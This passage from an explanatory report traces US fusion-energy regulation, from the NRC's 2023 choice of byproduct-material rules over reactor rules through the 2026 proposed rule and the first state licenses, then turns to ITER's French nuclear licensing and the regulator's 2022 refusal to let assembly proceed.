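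The third option was a hybrid, in which the staff would set a threshold, based perhaps on the tritium inventory or the estimated dose to neighbors, and license machines below it under the byproduct rules and machines above it as utilization facilities. The staff also considered writing a single set of graded requirements for all fusion machines, but dropped the idea because the byproduct rules could already be graded in much the same way. By November 2022 they were describing the hybrid as a two-phase process. The byproduct rules would come first, for machines that companies might build soon, and the threshold and stricter rules would follow with experience.

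In the September draft, the staff said the hybrid would match the rules to the hazard, but they also listed its drawbacks. It would need a longer rulemaking, a sensible line would be hard to draw across so many designs and fuels, companies would not know which rules would apply to them, and some stakeholders wanted to see the first plants run before anyone discussed it further. The staff also noted that the industry did not foresee commercial plants with large tritium inventories, which would have made the line unnecessary.

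In January the NRC staff recommended the hybrid anyway. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, quotes them as saying this would let them regulate machines "based on their potential hazards". Between the two papers, the agency's own safety advisers had argued forcefully to them for a dividing line.

### A fusion machine as a particle accelerator

The byproduct option depended on the legal argument that fusion fit a definition of byproduct material Congress had widened in 2005. The wider definition covered anything "made radioactive by use of a particle accelerator" and produced for a commercial, medical or research use. For fusion to qualify, the machine had to count as an accelerator and its radioactive material had to be produced for one of those uses.

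Under the NRC's definition, a particle accelerator is a machine that can accelerate charged particles in a vacuum and discharge the resulting radiation into a medium, usually at energies above 1 million electronvolts. The staff compared this definition with a fusion machine. The plasma consists of charged particles in a vacuum, and heating it makes them move faster, which is a form of acceleration. The resulting radiation strikes the walls, which are a medium.

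The energies fit the definition less well. In a plasma at 150 million degrees Celsius, a typical nucleus has around 13,000 electronvolts, little more than a hundredth of the threshold. The staff relied instead on the products of the reaction, the helium nucleus and the neutron, which both exceed the threshold. Nearly all of their energy comes from the fusing nuclei, whereas in an ordinary accelerator the machine supplies it. The definition is loose enough to allow the staff's reading, but the staff acknowledged that the commissioners had not considered fusion when they adopted it in 2007.

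The requirement that the material be for use caused a similar difficulty. Tritium bred in a plant qualifies because the plant burns it as fuel, but activated steel is mostly waste. The staff pointed out that incidental material would qualify if the operator sold it to another licensee, though this did not obviously help with steel that had no buyer.

The ADVANCE Act removed both problems in July 2024 by classifying anything a fusion machine makes radioactive as byproduct material, whether or not anyone has a use for it. The legal classification no longer depends on the analogy, but the commissioners had only the analogy to rely on when they voted in 2023.

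### The near-term characteristics

The staff confined their advice to "near-term" fusion machines, which they defined by features shared by all the approaches that companies and laboratories are now pursuing, rather than by date. The rule the NRC proposed in 2026 lists five of these features. Wright (2023), in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-23-0001*, paraphrased the staff's paper and included a sixth, on weapons material.

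1. The machine contains no fissile material, so a self-sustaining neutron chain reaction is impossible.
2. In an accident or other abnormal event, the fusion reactions stop producing energy and radioactive material without anyone intervening.
3. The structures that contain radioactive material need no active cooling after shutdown to keep it confined.
4. In any credible accident, the radioactive material that could escape in significant amounts would give workers and the public only low doses, for example less than 1 rem to a person off site.
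5. Fusion continues only while engineered equipment keeps working, such as the systems that confine the plasma, maintain the vacuum, inject fuel and supply heat.
6. The machine does not use or produce "special nuclear material" (plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium), and nobody could readily adapt it to do so in a way that created a significant risk of weapons spreading. Current designs are also absent from the "trigger list" of nuclear equipment that suppliers export only under international safeguards.

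Wright's version of the fourth characteristic covers sabotage as well as accidents. The NRC's 2026 wording mentions only credible accident scenarios.

Fusion involves no chain reaction and needs working equipment because of its physics. Both claims hold for any machine that contains no uranium or plutonium, and the NRC staff said they would treat a design that did contain them like an advanced fission reactor. The claims about cooling and dose are predictions that depend on a plant's power output, its materials and the amount of tritium it holds, so they could hold for a small pilot machine but not for a power station. The NRC's safety advisers focused their criticism on these predictions.

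### The advisory committee's objection

Congress set up the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in the 1950s to give the country's nuclear regulator independent technical advice. The committee reviewed the September draft and sent its conclusions to the NRC's chair on 21 October 2022 in a letter titled *Draft SECY White Paper on Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems*.

The committee did not dispute the staff's view of today's experiments, which use little tritium, run in short pulses and barely activate their structures, but it was worried about power plants. Activation, tritium breeding and radioactive dust become serious only when a machine produces a lot of fusion power for long periods. Such a machine also has to run hot to make electricity, and tritium passes through hot metal far more easily than through cold metal. The committee wrote that such plants might resemble fission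 reactors more than accelerators, and that it was "incorrect to state categorically" that their radiological hazards were much lower than those of existing reactors.

It therefore recommended the hybrid, with byproduct licensing only for facilities with low tritium inventories and minimal activation. As example limits, it suggested less than 10 grams of "active" tritium, and neutron exposure below 0.01 megawatt-years per square meter of wall, or 0.1 displacements per atom. At 0.1 displacements per atom, neutrons have knocked the wall's atoms out of place an average of once for every ten atoms.

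A working power plant would soon exceed the activation limit. If neutrons delivered one megawatt to each square meter of wall, roughly what power plant designers assume, the wall would reach 0.01 megawatt-years per square meter in less than four days.

The tritium limit is almost as restrictive. Developers expect to have 5 to 10 million curies at their plants. At roughly 10,000 curies per gram, that is 500 to 1,000 grams, or 50 to 100 times the committee's limit.

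| Quantity of tritium | Grams | Curies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested limit for byproduct licensing (active tritium) | 10 | 100,000 | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards |
| Largest release that would not call for evacuation | About 50 | 500,000 | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards |
| Staff's expectation for a commercial plant, 2022 | Under 100 | Under 1 million | NRC |
| Developers' expectation, reported in 2026 | 500 to 1,000 | 5 to 10 million | NRC |
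| Maximum at ITER | 4,000 | 40 million | NRC |

The 50- to 100-fold ratio probably overstates the gap. The committee's limit applies to active tritium, roughly the part that circulates through the machine and the processing plant, while the developers' figures appear to cover everything on site, including tritium in storage. Even if only a tenth of the total were active, a plant would still have 5 to 10 times the limit.

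The committee calculated that, even in the worst case, a plant could release no more than about 50 grams of tritium and stay within the Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for avoiding an evacuation. That is 5 to 10 percent of what developers expect to hold, so a plant would have to divide its tritium among separate systems that could not all fail together. The limit fits reasonably well with the British estimates. The guidelines start at 10 millisieverts, so if the dose rises in proportion to the release, a kilogram would give about 200 millisieverts. British officials put the dose from a total failure at under a sievert for a plant with a few kilograms.

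The committee disagreed most sharply with the staff over decay heat. It estimated that the structures of a deuterium-tritium power plant would give off between 0.01 and 1 megawatt per cubic meter after shutdown, compared with about 0.03 to 0.08 for a gas-cooled fission reactor and 0.5 to 1 for an ordinary water-cooled one. The high values for fusion come from parts such as the tungsten armor that faces the plasma, and the low ones from deep inside the blanket where the plant breeds tritium. The committee concluded that designers could not assume the heat was negligible and would have to manage it actively in the plant's design.

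These figures are heat per cubic meter, and the armor is thin. A few millimeters of hot tungsten contain much less total heat than a reactor core, and can pass it to the large mass of cooler steel behind them. The comparison does not prove that a fusion structure would melt. The committee wrote that the outcome would depend on the design, whereas the staff relied on European studies that had ruled out melting.

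The committee also thought the staff had chosen too mild an accident. In the draft, a cracked vessel stops the reaction and lets air in faster than tritium can get out. This had been a fair description of the Joint European Torus, which had low gain and little activation, but in a power plant the incoming air would meet hot surfaces and radioactive dust and could react chemically with both. A power plant's magnets would also store 10 to 100 gigajoules, and an electric arc from a failing coil could melt part of a barrier meant to contain the tritium. The committee felt the staff had neglected decades of work on these hazards, including tests in Japan of air entering a vacuum vessel and studies of magnet arcs in European experiments and American computer models.

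The committee expected the utilization-facility rules to over-regulate many fusion machines, but thought the byproduct-material rules might not push designers to do the thorough safety analysis a power plant needs. It predicted that as machines grew, the NRC would add requirements to the byproduct rules until they looked much like the reactor rules the agency had avoided.

The staff replied on 7 November 2022 in the NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2022). They accepted that some future machines might need the heavier framework and promised to consider the suggested limits, but said the committee was thinking of older and larger designs. They expected a commercial plant to hold less than 100 grams of tritium, with 0.1 gram or less in the vacuum chamber. They also expected any accidental release to give the public a dose below 1 rem. They found no technical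 reason why the byproduct rules could not include tritium confinement requirements.

Within four years the NRC was reporting tritium inventories at least five times as large. This weakens the staff's reply, because the case for the lighter rules now depends on how well a plant confines its tritium, not on how little it holds. The committee had said confinement was the safety function that mattered most. The larger inventories do not show that the plants are unsafe, and the agency still expects doses from credible accidents to stay below 1 rem.

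### Why the commissioners rejected the hybrid

All five commissioners chose the byproduct rules, though the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2023) lists four of them as approving the staff's paper in part and disapproving it in part, and Wright as approving it. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2023), issued on 13 April, made the choice official. Annie Caputo voted first, on 7 February, and published her vote at once, which the law firm Hogan Lovells calls a rare move in *NRC Commissioners vote on regulatory framework for fusion* (2023). Jeff Baran and Wright voted in early March, and Christopher Hanson, the chair, and Bradley Crowell voted on 31 March.

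Their main argument was that the byproduct rules would give companies more certainty. Under the hybrid, a company could spend years designing a plant before the NRC decided which rules applied to it. Crowell (2023), in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-23-0001*, wrote that fixing the dividing line by rule would probably create uncertainty that "could unreasonably inhibit continued technological development". Hanson wanted a framework that would be ready "in time for likely application submittals", and the byproduct option required only a short rulemaking. He said in the NRC's (2023) press release announcing the decision that the agency should give as much certainty as it could "given what we know today".

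Wright and Caputo cited the agency's Efficiency Principle, under which the burden of regulation should be consistent with how much it reduces risk. Wright thought reactor requirements would make fusion machines only slightly safer. Caputo agreed with the staff that the byproduct rules fit the machines' "low level of risk".

Crowell also had a legal reason, citing the staff's January paper for the view that near-term machines were unlikely to meet the legal definition of a utilization facility. The staff had been less sure in September, when they concluded that every commercial design then known could affect public health and safety, which is one of the tests in that definition.

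In February 2023 members of Congress in the Fusion Caucus (2023) wrote to stress that fusion involved no high-level waste and no chance of a meltdown. In March the nuclear power committee of the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors (2023), whose members run state radiation programs, endorsed the positions Caputo and Baran had taken. Crowell noted the states' support but wanted them to be able to hand the work back to the NRC if fusion plants took more staff and money than they had expected.

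He also answered the advisory committee more directly than the other commissioners did. He acknowledged its support for the hybrid but was persuaded that the byproduct rules could be scaled up where necessary, in emergency planning, security, waste, decommissioning funding and facility design. The NRC's powers over individual licenses are broad enough for that, but the committee had doubted whether regulators working plant by plant would ask for enough, and whether a designer would do a reactor-grade safety analysis if no rule required one.

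The two approaches would have differed less for the first plants than the argument suggests. The staff's hybrid also began with the byproduct rules and left for later where to draw the line between them and the reactor rules. The commissioners refused to commit to drawing that line. They kept the option, but a company that has built a plant under the byproduct rules will have a strong case against moving to the reactor rules.

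When the NRC released a draft of its fusion rule in December 2024, two of its staff members attached a dissent. They wrote that fusion power plants could have hazards and waste "significantly beyond those of particle accelerators", because they would produce far more power and run much hotter. The dissent appears in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New NRC Draft Rule for Licensing Fusion Reactors* (2024), where Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, accused the commissioners of taking the word of industry lobbyists. The UCS, a longstanding critic of the NRC, also objected that the agency would be regulating the radioactive material and not the safe operation of the machine. The byproduct rules do start with the material, but they also require an applicant to describe its machine, its procedures and the systems that control radiation.

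### Weapons material

The three options were all about accidents, waste and radiation. Crowell pointed out that the staff had expressly set aside the question of whether someone could use a fusion machine to make material for nuclear weapons.

A fusion machine does not need uranium or plutonium and would not normally produce either. But it produces many neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. An operator could make weapons material by putting uranium in the blanket around the plasma, where the lithium should go. Crowell cited a 2012 paper by Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston, *Proliferation risks of magnetic fusion energy*, which examined three ways this might happen. A state might build a secret machine, covertly divert neutrons in a plant that inspectors knew about, or abandon its treaty commitments and make the material openly. Glaser and Goldston concluded that the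 risk would be much lower than with fission if designers allowed for safeguards. Uranium has no legitimate use in a fusion plant, so inspectors who found any would know that something was wrong. A state that broke its commitments would also start without any weapons material, whereas one with a fission plant would already have plutonium in its spent fuel.

Two fusion companies, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Helion, had asked in letters whether their machines could be significant for national security in this way. One letter proposed relying on existing export controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. It also suggested "controls-by-design", which means building a machine so that misuse would be hard to carry out or easy to detect. Crowell wanted the staff to examine these ideas when they wrote the rule. His colleagues agreed, and the April 2023 decision included an instruction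 to find out whether such controls were necessary.

In 2026 the NRC proposed no new export controls. The Department of Commerce already controls exports of fusion machines, lithium-6 and tritium-handling equipment, and the NRC controls exports of tritium, which has uses in nuclear weapons. International inspectors apply safeguards to nuclear material, and a fusion machine contains none. The international guidelines for nuclear suppliers explicitly exclude fusion reactors for the same reason. The NRC explained that safeguards would apply automatically if someone used a machine's neutrons to irradiate uranium.

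This is legally sound, but it offers less protection in practice than it seems to. Safeguards begin once the uranium is declared or discovered, and a covert operator would be hiding it. Glaser and Goldston's reassuring conclusion depends on someone being able to look for it. The concern is greater for machines sold abroad than for those in the United States, because the United States already has nuclear weapons. The NRC asked the public whether it should propose controls after all, and said that the government could revisit the matter if the international bodies changed their view.

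### When the staff must report back

As a safeguard against their own mistakes, the commissioners required the staff to notify them and recommend what to do if the staff, in consultation with the Agreement States, decide that an anticipated design presents hazards "sufficiently beyond those of near-term fusion technologies".

This review trigger has some advantages over the British one. It applies to an anticipated design, so the staff can act before anyone builds it, and it is clear who makes the judgment, which British ministers left open. But the American instruction sets no schedule and gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently."

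Wright had proposed a firmer rule, under which the staff would return to the commissioners whenever they found a future design that lacked any of the six characteristics. A developer or a critic could have applied that checklist as well as the staff. Crowell's version was close to the final text, except that it referred to a "reasonably plausible" design and named national security alongside public health. The adopted wording leaves more to the staff's discretion.

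The staff can still compare designs with the near-term characteristics. A design would clearly fall outside them if it needed active cooling after shutdown or could expose a neighbor to more than 1 rem in a credible accident. None of the characteristics includes a figure for tritium, so a larger tritium inventory would not put a design outside them. The rise from under 100 grams to as much as a kilogram therefore did not by itself require the staff to report anything.

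The trigger also relies on information that may reach state regulators before the NRC. A company building in an Agreement State applies to the state, so state officials will often see a detailed design first, and the NRC's staff will depend on them to recognize an unusual hazard and report it.

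## The American fusion rule and the first state licenses

By late November 2026, at least three states had licensed companies to operate fusion machines, while the NRC's fusion rule was still a proposal. The states could do this because the NRC's commissioners chose in 2023 to regulate fusion machines under the byproduct material framework, and Congress wrote that choice into law a year later.

### What Congress changed in 2024

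The ADVANCE Act became law on 9 July 2024. Section 205 defines a fusion machine as one that can transform atomic nuclei through fusion into different elements, isotopes or particles, and can directly capture and use the products. Congress did not define fusion itself or specify a fuel, size or method of confinement, so the definition covers both a small proton-boron device and a gigawatt tokamak.

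Section 205 also exempts fusion machines from the condition that someone must have a use for the radioactive material. That condition, which still applies to other accelerators, had left the status of activated steel in doubt.

The Clean Air Task Force describes this as Congress codifying the commissioners' decision. That is correct for the radioactive material, but section 205 did not change the definition of a utilization facility, so a future commission could still argue that some very large machine also belonged in that category. A company's strong reply would be that Congress had considered fusion and put it with accelerators.

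Congress also told the NRC to report by July 2025 on how it might license mass-manufactured fusion machines. The 2026 proposal does not cover mass production or standard designs, so a company planning dozens of identical machines could not use it to get the design approved once for all of them.

### The proposed rule

The NRC published its proposed rule on 26 February 2026 and took comments until 27 May. The rule would amend ten parts of the agency's regulations, most of them only to update a definition. The text written for fusion is little more than a page long. It lists what an application must contain, adds a test for granting the license and a requirement on waste, and extends the rules on records and inspections. The agency also issued much longer draft guidance, but guidance does not bind applicants.

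The proposed rule is deliberately brief. The NRC would set the dose limits and let each company choose how to meet them, because designs are still changing and differ widely. A commentary by the law firm Orrick, *NRC Proposed Fusion Rule Further Clarifies Path for Commercial Deployment* (2026), concludes that this approach lowers barriers to early deployment but leaves developers with more responsibility for making their own safety case.

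### From application to license

In 38 of the 39 Agreement States, a company applies to the state for a fusion machine license. The NRC would license a machine in states without an agreement and in Wyoming, whose agreement covers only waste from uranium milling and certain raw nuclear materials.

The applicant states which radioactive substances it will use and produce, in what quantities and forms, and gives a general description of the machine. It also summarizes the operating and emergency procedures related to radiation. This summary must include diagrams of the shielding, interlocks, access controls and radiation monitors, the procedures for handling and tracking radioactive material, and any other equipment that controls radiation. In a tritium-burning plant, that other equipment would presumably include the vacuum vessel and the tritium recovery system.

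The applicant also explains who is responsible for radiation safety and what qualifies them, how it will train staff, how it will inspect and maintain the machine, and how it will estimate its radioactive inventory. The estimation method matters more than it would for a hospital or a factory, because a fusion machine makes new radioactive material for as long as it runs.

An applicant to the NRC would also submit an environmental report, unless its project fell into a category that the agency had already found harmless. The staff would then write an environmental assessment, followed by a full environmental impact statement only if they found significant effects or the commissioners asked for one. States do not have to copy this requirement. Several have similar laws, but a company applying in a state without one could avoid the report.

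The NRC would leave unchanged an older requirement that covers accidents. Anyone who wants to hold more than a listed quantity of unsealed radioactive material must either show that a release would give a person off site no more than 1 rem (or 5 rem to the thyroid) or submit an emergency plan for responding to a release. Either way, the applicant needs on-site procedures for anything from a minor spill to an incident that brings in the fire service.

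The applicant does the 1 rem calculation, and the regulator reviews it. The result depends heavily on how much material the applicant assumes will escape. A company that keeps its tritium in separate systems, none of which could release the roughly 50 grams that the advisory committee equated with 1 rem, would need no off-site plan unless it assumed that everything escaped at once. The test therefore gives designers a good incentive to divide up their tritium, but it also rewards optimistic assumptions about which systems can fail together.

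Some licensees will also have to set aside money for decommissioning, depending on how much radioactive material would remain at the end. The NRC would grant the license if the application showed adequate training and planning to operate and decommission the machine safely and met the general requirements of the Atomic Energy Act.

### What the rule leaves open

The NRC does not yet know which activation products fusion machines will create, so two parts of the rule are incomplete. These products depend on the structural alloys and their impurities, and companies have not chosen the alloys or, in some cases, developed them.

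The tables that sort low-level radioactive waste into classes reflect the waste regulators expected in the early 1980s. The advisory committee had suggested revising them for fusion, but the agency decided it lacked the information. Instead, a fusion company would have to show that its waste matches the general description of an existing class, or send it to a disposal site that has studied what would happen if someone later dug into it by accident. The dose to that person could not exceed 0.5 rem a year. This is a reasonable stopgap because it limits the harm without requiring anyone to predict what the waste will contain.

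The NRC requires extra security for a list of especially dangerous radioactive materials. Tritium is not on the list, and some activation products from fusion may not be either. The agency would decide case by case whether a plant needed more guards or barriers, and would impose them through license conditions or orders. It can do that only once it knows which alloys the plant will use, and by then changing them may be expensive for the company.

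The rule would also offer an alternative pathway for unusual machines. An applicant whose design does not fit the standard description of shielding, handling procedures and controls could explain how its machine differs and why it would still be safe. It would have to supply whatever the NRC's staff had requested in pre-application talks. This gives the staff considerable discretion and makes those talks, which are otherwise voluntary, close to compulsory for a novel design. States need not adopt the pathway and may handle unusual designs in their own way, but they must use an essentially identical definition of a fusion machine and pursue the same main objectives in what they ask of applicants.

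Tritium accounting may prove the hardest problem. Under existing rules, an operator must file a report if more than 10 millicuries of tritium is still missing after 30 days, and must immediately report a loss of a curie or more if people outside might be exposed. Ten millicuries is about a microgram, or one or two billionths of what a plant would hold. The plant would also be burning tritium, breeding more and losing some into its steel. One Agreement State has already exempted a licensee that could not track amounts this small, and the NRC asked the public whether it should raise the thresholds.

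The tritium thresholds could be raised. A threshold a thousand times higher would be 10 curies, or about a milligram, whereas a nuclear weapon that uses tritium needs grams of it. Measurement is the greater difficulty, because a 1 percent error in a one-kilogram inventory is 10 grams. An operator could therefore lose a militarily useful amount without seeing anything unusual in its records.

### What the NRC's cost estimate counts

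The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2026) estimates the rule's net benefit at about $1.38 million in present value at a 7 percent discount rate, and $3.25 million at 3 percent.

| Thousands of 2023 dollars | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies applying for licenses | 2,027 | 0 | 2,027 |
| Agreement States | 177 | 544 | −367 |
| NRC | 34 | 314 | −280 |
| Total (rounded) | 2,239 | 858 | 1,381 |

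Companies would save money because they would spend less time working out how general rules apply to their machines, while the states would bear the cost of revising their own regulations. The estimate runs to 2045, by which time the NRC's staff expect 147 fusion machines, with a range from 5 to 882. The upper figure is the number of combined-cycle gas plants that American utilities now run. The companies' saving is about $14,000 for each of the 147 machines.

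The estimate leaves out accidents, radiation doses and the value of fusion power. The staff's baseline assumes that the byproduct rules already govern fusion, so they reasoned that the new rule clarifies existing duties and should change neither safety nor the number of machines. The estimate therefore can't be used to judge whether the commissioners were right to prefer the byproduct rules to the reactor rules.

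The analysis also explains why fusion needs a license at all. Without one, a company could save money by storing and dumping radioactive material carelessly. Lawsuits would be a weak deterrent, because it is hard to trace an illness to an exposure nobody recorded, and a company might be unable to pay for a serious accident.

### Comments on the proposal

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, summarized its comment on the rule in *The Fusion Framework*. It supports the byproduct route as proportionate to the hazards of near-term machines, but considers the rule a foundation that needs more work. It thinks fixed thresholds are a poor fit for tritium in a plant that constantly breeds, burns and recirculates it. It also objects that the rule barely addresses safeguards against weapons use, and that the NRC is deciding how to regulate fusion waste before finishing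 its wider revision of the waste rules.

The institute's most practical criticism concerns emergency plans, which would be optional for a plant that stayed below 1 rem. The NRC's separate proposal for certain fission reactors, known as Part 57, is stricter, and the institute suggests that requiring even a simple plan would be more consistent. This seems right, because a short plan costs little and would protect neighbors if the applicant's calculation turned out to be wrong.

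Earlier, the Union of Concerned Scientists and two dissenting NRC staff members had criticized the December 2024 draft more sharply, calling it too weak for power plants. Four states, including Tennessee, also commented on a preliminary version.

The existing rules that the fusion proposal builds on are also changing. A 2025 executive order directed the NRC to re-examine its regulations, and on 18 May 2026 the agency proposed separate amendments to its byproduct rules, according to Morgan Lewis, a law firm. The Breakthrough Institute expects the fusion rule to come after several of these revisions and to inherit much from them. On 2 September, Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026) described the fusion rule as proposed, and the NRC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The statutory deadline is 31 December 2027.

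### Type One Energy in Tennessee

Type One Energy plans to build a stellarator, which uses magnets to twist the plasma and is related to the tokamak. It applied to Tennessee for a license in January 2026, before the state had rules written for fusion. Those rules took effect on 9 June, and the state announced the license on 31 August, less than twelve weeks later, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee issues licence for fusion plant* (2026).

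The license allows Type One to break ground on the first phase of its project at Bull Run, a former coal plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority. The company intends to build a prototype there, Infinity One, and then a 400-megawatt power plant, Infinity Two, with full startup by 2034. World Nuclear News describes the license as covering construction of the power plant, but Nuclear Newswire describes it as a license to operate a fusion machine. The company's chief executive called it an "initial" license, which suggests he expects to need further approvals before the larger plant runs.

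Eight months is quick for a first-of-a-kind plant. Tennessee's officials were writing the rules while they had their first application in hand, and they had reasons to want it to succeed. The commissioner whose department issued the license said it confirmed the state's standing as a "global hub for nuclear innovation". This doesn't show that the review was poor, but British respondents had raised a similar worry about regulators who take advice from fusion's promoters.

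### Licenses in other states

| State | Company | License | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Helion | Radioactive materials; radioactive air emissions | Reported 18 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Type One Energy | Byproduct material, under fusion-specific rules | Announced 31 August 2026 |
| New Mexico | Pacific Fusion | Possession and use of tritium | Announced 20 November 2026 |

Helion's licenses are for Orion, a power plant at Malaga in Washington. The company says they make it the first in the world with the approvals needed to build and operate a fusion power plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026). Helion started on the supporting buildings in July 2025, almost a year before it got the licenses, at the risk that the state might refuse them. Tennessee makes the narrower claim that it was the first state to issue a license under rules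 written for fusion.

Pacific Fusion's machine in Albuquerque is a demonstration rather than a power station. According to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion secures key licence for New Mexico campus* (2026), the company aims to release more fusion energy than the machine initially stores, and to do so by 2030, and says it will hold only small amounts of tritium in a closed system. The machine is also meant to support research on the American nuclear stockpile.

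The licensing status of Commonwealth Fusion Systems is less clear. In February 2026 the NRC noted that one Agreement State had already licensed a fusion machine under construction, without naming it. SPARC, the company's tokamak in Massachusetts, would fit that description. In October, *Is nuclear fusion the future of energy in Virginia?* (Hafner, 2026) still described ARC, the power plant the company wants to build in Virginia, as a proposal.

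### Did the rules bring in money?

Supporters of early rules expected them to attract private capital. *NRC Proposes Regulatory Framework for Fusion* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) makes the usual argument that clear rules reduce ambiguity for investors. Private fusion firms received almost $10 billion over the past decade, according to Gibney, and Banks reported a jump of $4.5 billion in 2026. Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced on 30 July that it had raised another $1 billion, according to Proctor's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (2026). The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, counted 29 fusion companies in the United States in July 2025.

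These figures cannot show that the rules caused the investment. Firms were already raising billions in 2022, and their plans were one reason the NRC acted, so the investment had some influence on the rules. NIF's break-even shot, four months before the commissioners' decision, gave investors a separate reason for optimism. A single large deal can also shift the totals. Commonwealth's latest deal equals about a tenth of what Gibney counted for the whole industry over ten years. Surveys in which most firms expect commercial power by the 2030s measure the confidence of companies seeking investment.

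No one can observe how the American fusion industry would have fared under reactor rules. The NRC expects the new rule to have little effect on how many machines companies build, but the agency was comparing it with the byproduct regulations already in force. The 2023 decision not to license fusion machines as reactors may have mattered much more to investors, but nobody has measured whether it did.

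Where companies chose to build is slightly more informative. Type One moved its headquarters to Tennessee in 2024, two years before the state had fusion rules. The region it chose already had a national laboratory and a large public utility.

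## France licenses ITER as a nuclear installation

The best available evidence of how nuclear licensing affects a fusion project comes from ITER, the experimental tokamak in southern France. Its partners are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. ITER will not generate electricity. It began the French licensing process in 2002 and is still going through it.

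### Why ITER needs a nuclear license

French law classifies a site as an *installation nucléaire de base*, or basic nuclear installation, if it holds more than a set quantity of radioactive material, whatever the material is used for. *Managing the Design & Construction of ITER*, a chapter by Taylor, Casci and colleagues in the project's engineering handbook, puts the threshold for tritium at around 27 grams. ITER may hold 4,000 grams, about 150 times as much, and its activated metal exceeds a separate limit. Sites below the thresholds come under the ordinary rules for industrial plants that could harm their surroundings.

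The category is much broader than reactors. It includes fuel plants, laboratories, some accelerators and a cobalt-60 irradiator in Marseille, the type of facility the NRC's staff took as a precedent. So the French label alone does not mean that officials think a site is as dangerous as a reactor. But the threshold is low enough that the 500 to 1,000 grams of tritium American developers expect to hold would exceed it 20 to 40 times over.

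### From a safety outline to a decree

The regulator was then the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), and a separate institute, IRSN, gave it technical advice. The two merged in January 2025 to form ASNR. France's atomic energy commission started the licensing process in 2002, before ITER had a site or legally existed, by submitting a 113-page outline of the hazards and proposed safeguards to ASN's predecessor. A standing panel of independent experts added 15 recommendations.

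The ITER Organization, which runs the project, applied for authorization in January 2008. ASN asked for more detail in some 60 areas, and ITER took two years to supply it. The revised application had 14 parts, including an environmental study, a decommissioning plan and a preliminary safety report of about 4,000 pages with its annexes. In one part, ITER argued that local public services did not need to prepare for a radioactive release. IRSN took about 18 months to examine the application and sent some 700 questions.

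For seven weeks in the summer of 2011, residents could read the files in their town halls and question an independent commission. They asked about routine releases, traffic and the storage of tritium-contaminated waste. The commission and the expert panel both gave favorable opinions. ASN then recommended approval, with about 25 demands of its own and 162 commitments from ITER. The prime minister signed the authorizing decree on 9 November 2012, nearly five years after the application.

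*Décret no 2012-1248 du 9 novembre 2012* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2012) limits ITER to about 1 kilogram of tritium in the vacuum vessel and 700 megawatts of fusion power. The designers must limit the consequences of listed accidents, including a dust or hydrogen explosion in the vessel and large holes in the vessel wall. They must also rule out others, such as a major failure of the system that removes tritium from the air during an accident.

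### The refusal of January 2022

The decree did not allow ITER to build straight through to operation. ASN's *Décision no 2013-DC-0379 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 12 novembre 2013* (2013) set four hold points, where the operator must stop until the regulator agrees that work can continue. They apply to pouring the part of the concrete slab that supports the tokamak, building the cell for one of the heating systems, assembling the tokamak, and running hydrogen-helium plasmas. ASN also fixed design values, including a lifetime neutron exposure of 0.3 megawatt-years per square meter. The wall of a power plant would reach that in under four months, so even ITER's safety case does not cover the activation that a commercial plant would build up.

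ASN let ITER pour the slab in 2014 but asked for proof that the load would not be excessive before any equipment went in. On 1 February 2021, ITER requested permission to start assembling the tokamak, and the regulator had a year to decide. It refused on 25 January 2022 in a letter to ITER's director-general (ASN, 2022).

The first two of the vessel's nine steel sectors had the wrong dimensions where they were to be joined, so ASN could not be sure that ITER's methods for welding them and inspecting the welds would work. The sectors had been damaged on the way from South Korea, according to the *Physics Today* article *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear*.

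ITER had also not shown that it could protect its workers from radiation. It expected more neutrons over the machine's life than the design limit allowed, its radiation maps did not properly account for the gradual activation of materials, and its shielding design was unfinished. It had also reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release. In its letter, ASN called this material "fission products", but a machine without uranium does not make these, so ASN presumably meant activation products.

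The remaining objections concerned the building. ITER had changed the design in the preceding months, and its structural model did not include the new distribution of weight, a known defect (a gap between the slab and some of its earthquake bearings), or the most extreme earthquake.

The radiation and building problems were connected because thicker shielding would protect workers but put more weight on a slab that ITER had already poured. ASN asked ITER to explain what it would do if it could not solve both problems. It recommended a full design review with outside experts, asked for a new file on the finished design, and urged ITER not to make hard-to-reverse changes to the faulty sectors.

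In *The next step in ITER licensing*, Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, responded that hold points are a normal part of nuclear construction and that the refusal had not affected the schedule. He understood the hold to apply to welding the first two sectors together, the step ITER considered irreversible. In ASN's amended text, however, assembly begins when the operator puts the first component in place.

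ITER lowered its first module, a vessel sector with its thermal shield and two magnets, into the assembly pit that May. ASNR reported that three modules were in the pit by the end of 2025, but that assembly could begin only with its authorization. In practice, the hold applies to welding. The hold makes sense there because a crane can still lift a module out before welding, though ITER bears the risk of having to remove it.

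### Why ITER is late

ITER did have to lift the first module out. Inspectors found leaks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the magnets. The shield's panels carry about 23 kilometers of this pipe, and ITER traced the leaks to corrosion cracking. Engineers had hoped to repair the misshapen sector in the pit, but they could not reach the pipes without taking the module apart. ITER stopped assembly in late 2022 and resumed it in September 2024, after rebuilding the weld edges and replacing pipes. ASN's letter does not mention the thermal shield, and ITER itself had identified the errors in the sectors' dimensions.

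ITER replaced its 2016 schedule in 2024 and compared the two in a press summary (ITER, 2024). Pietro Barabaschi, who became ITER's director-general in 2022, gives the later dates in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (2025).

| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
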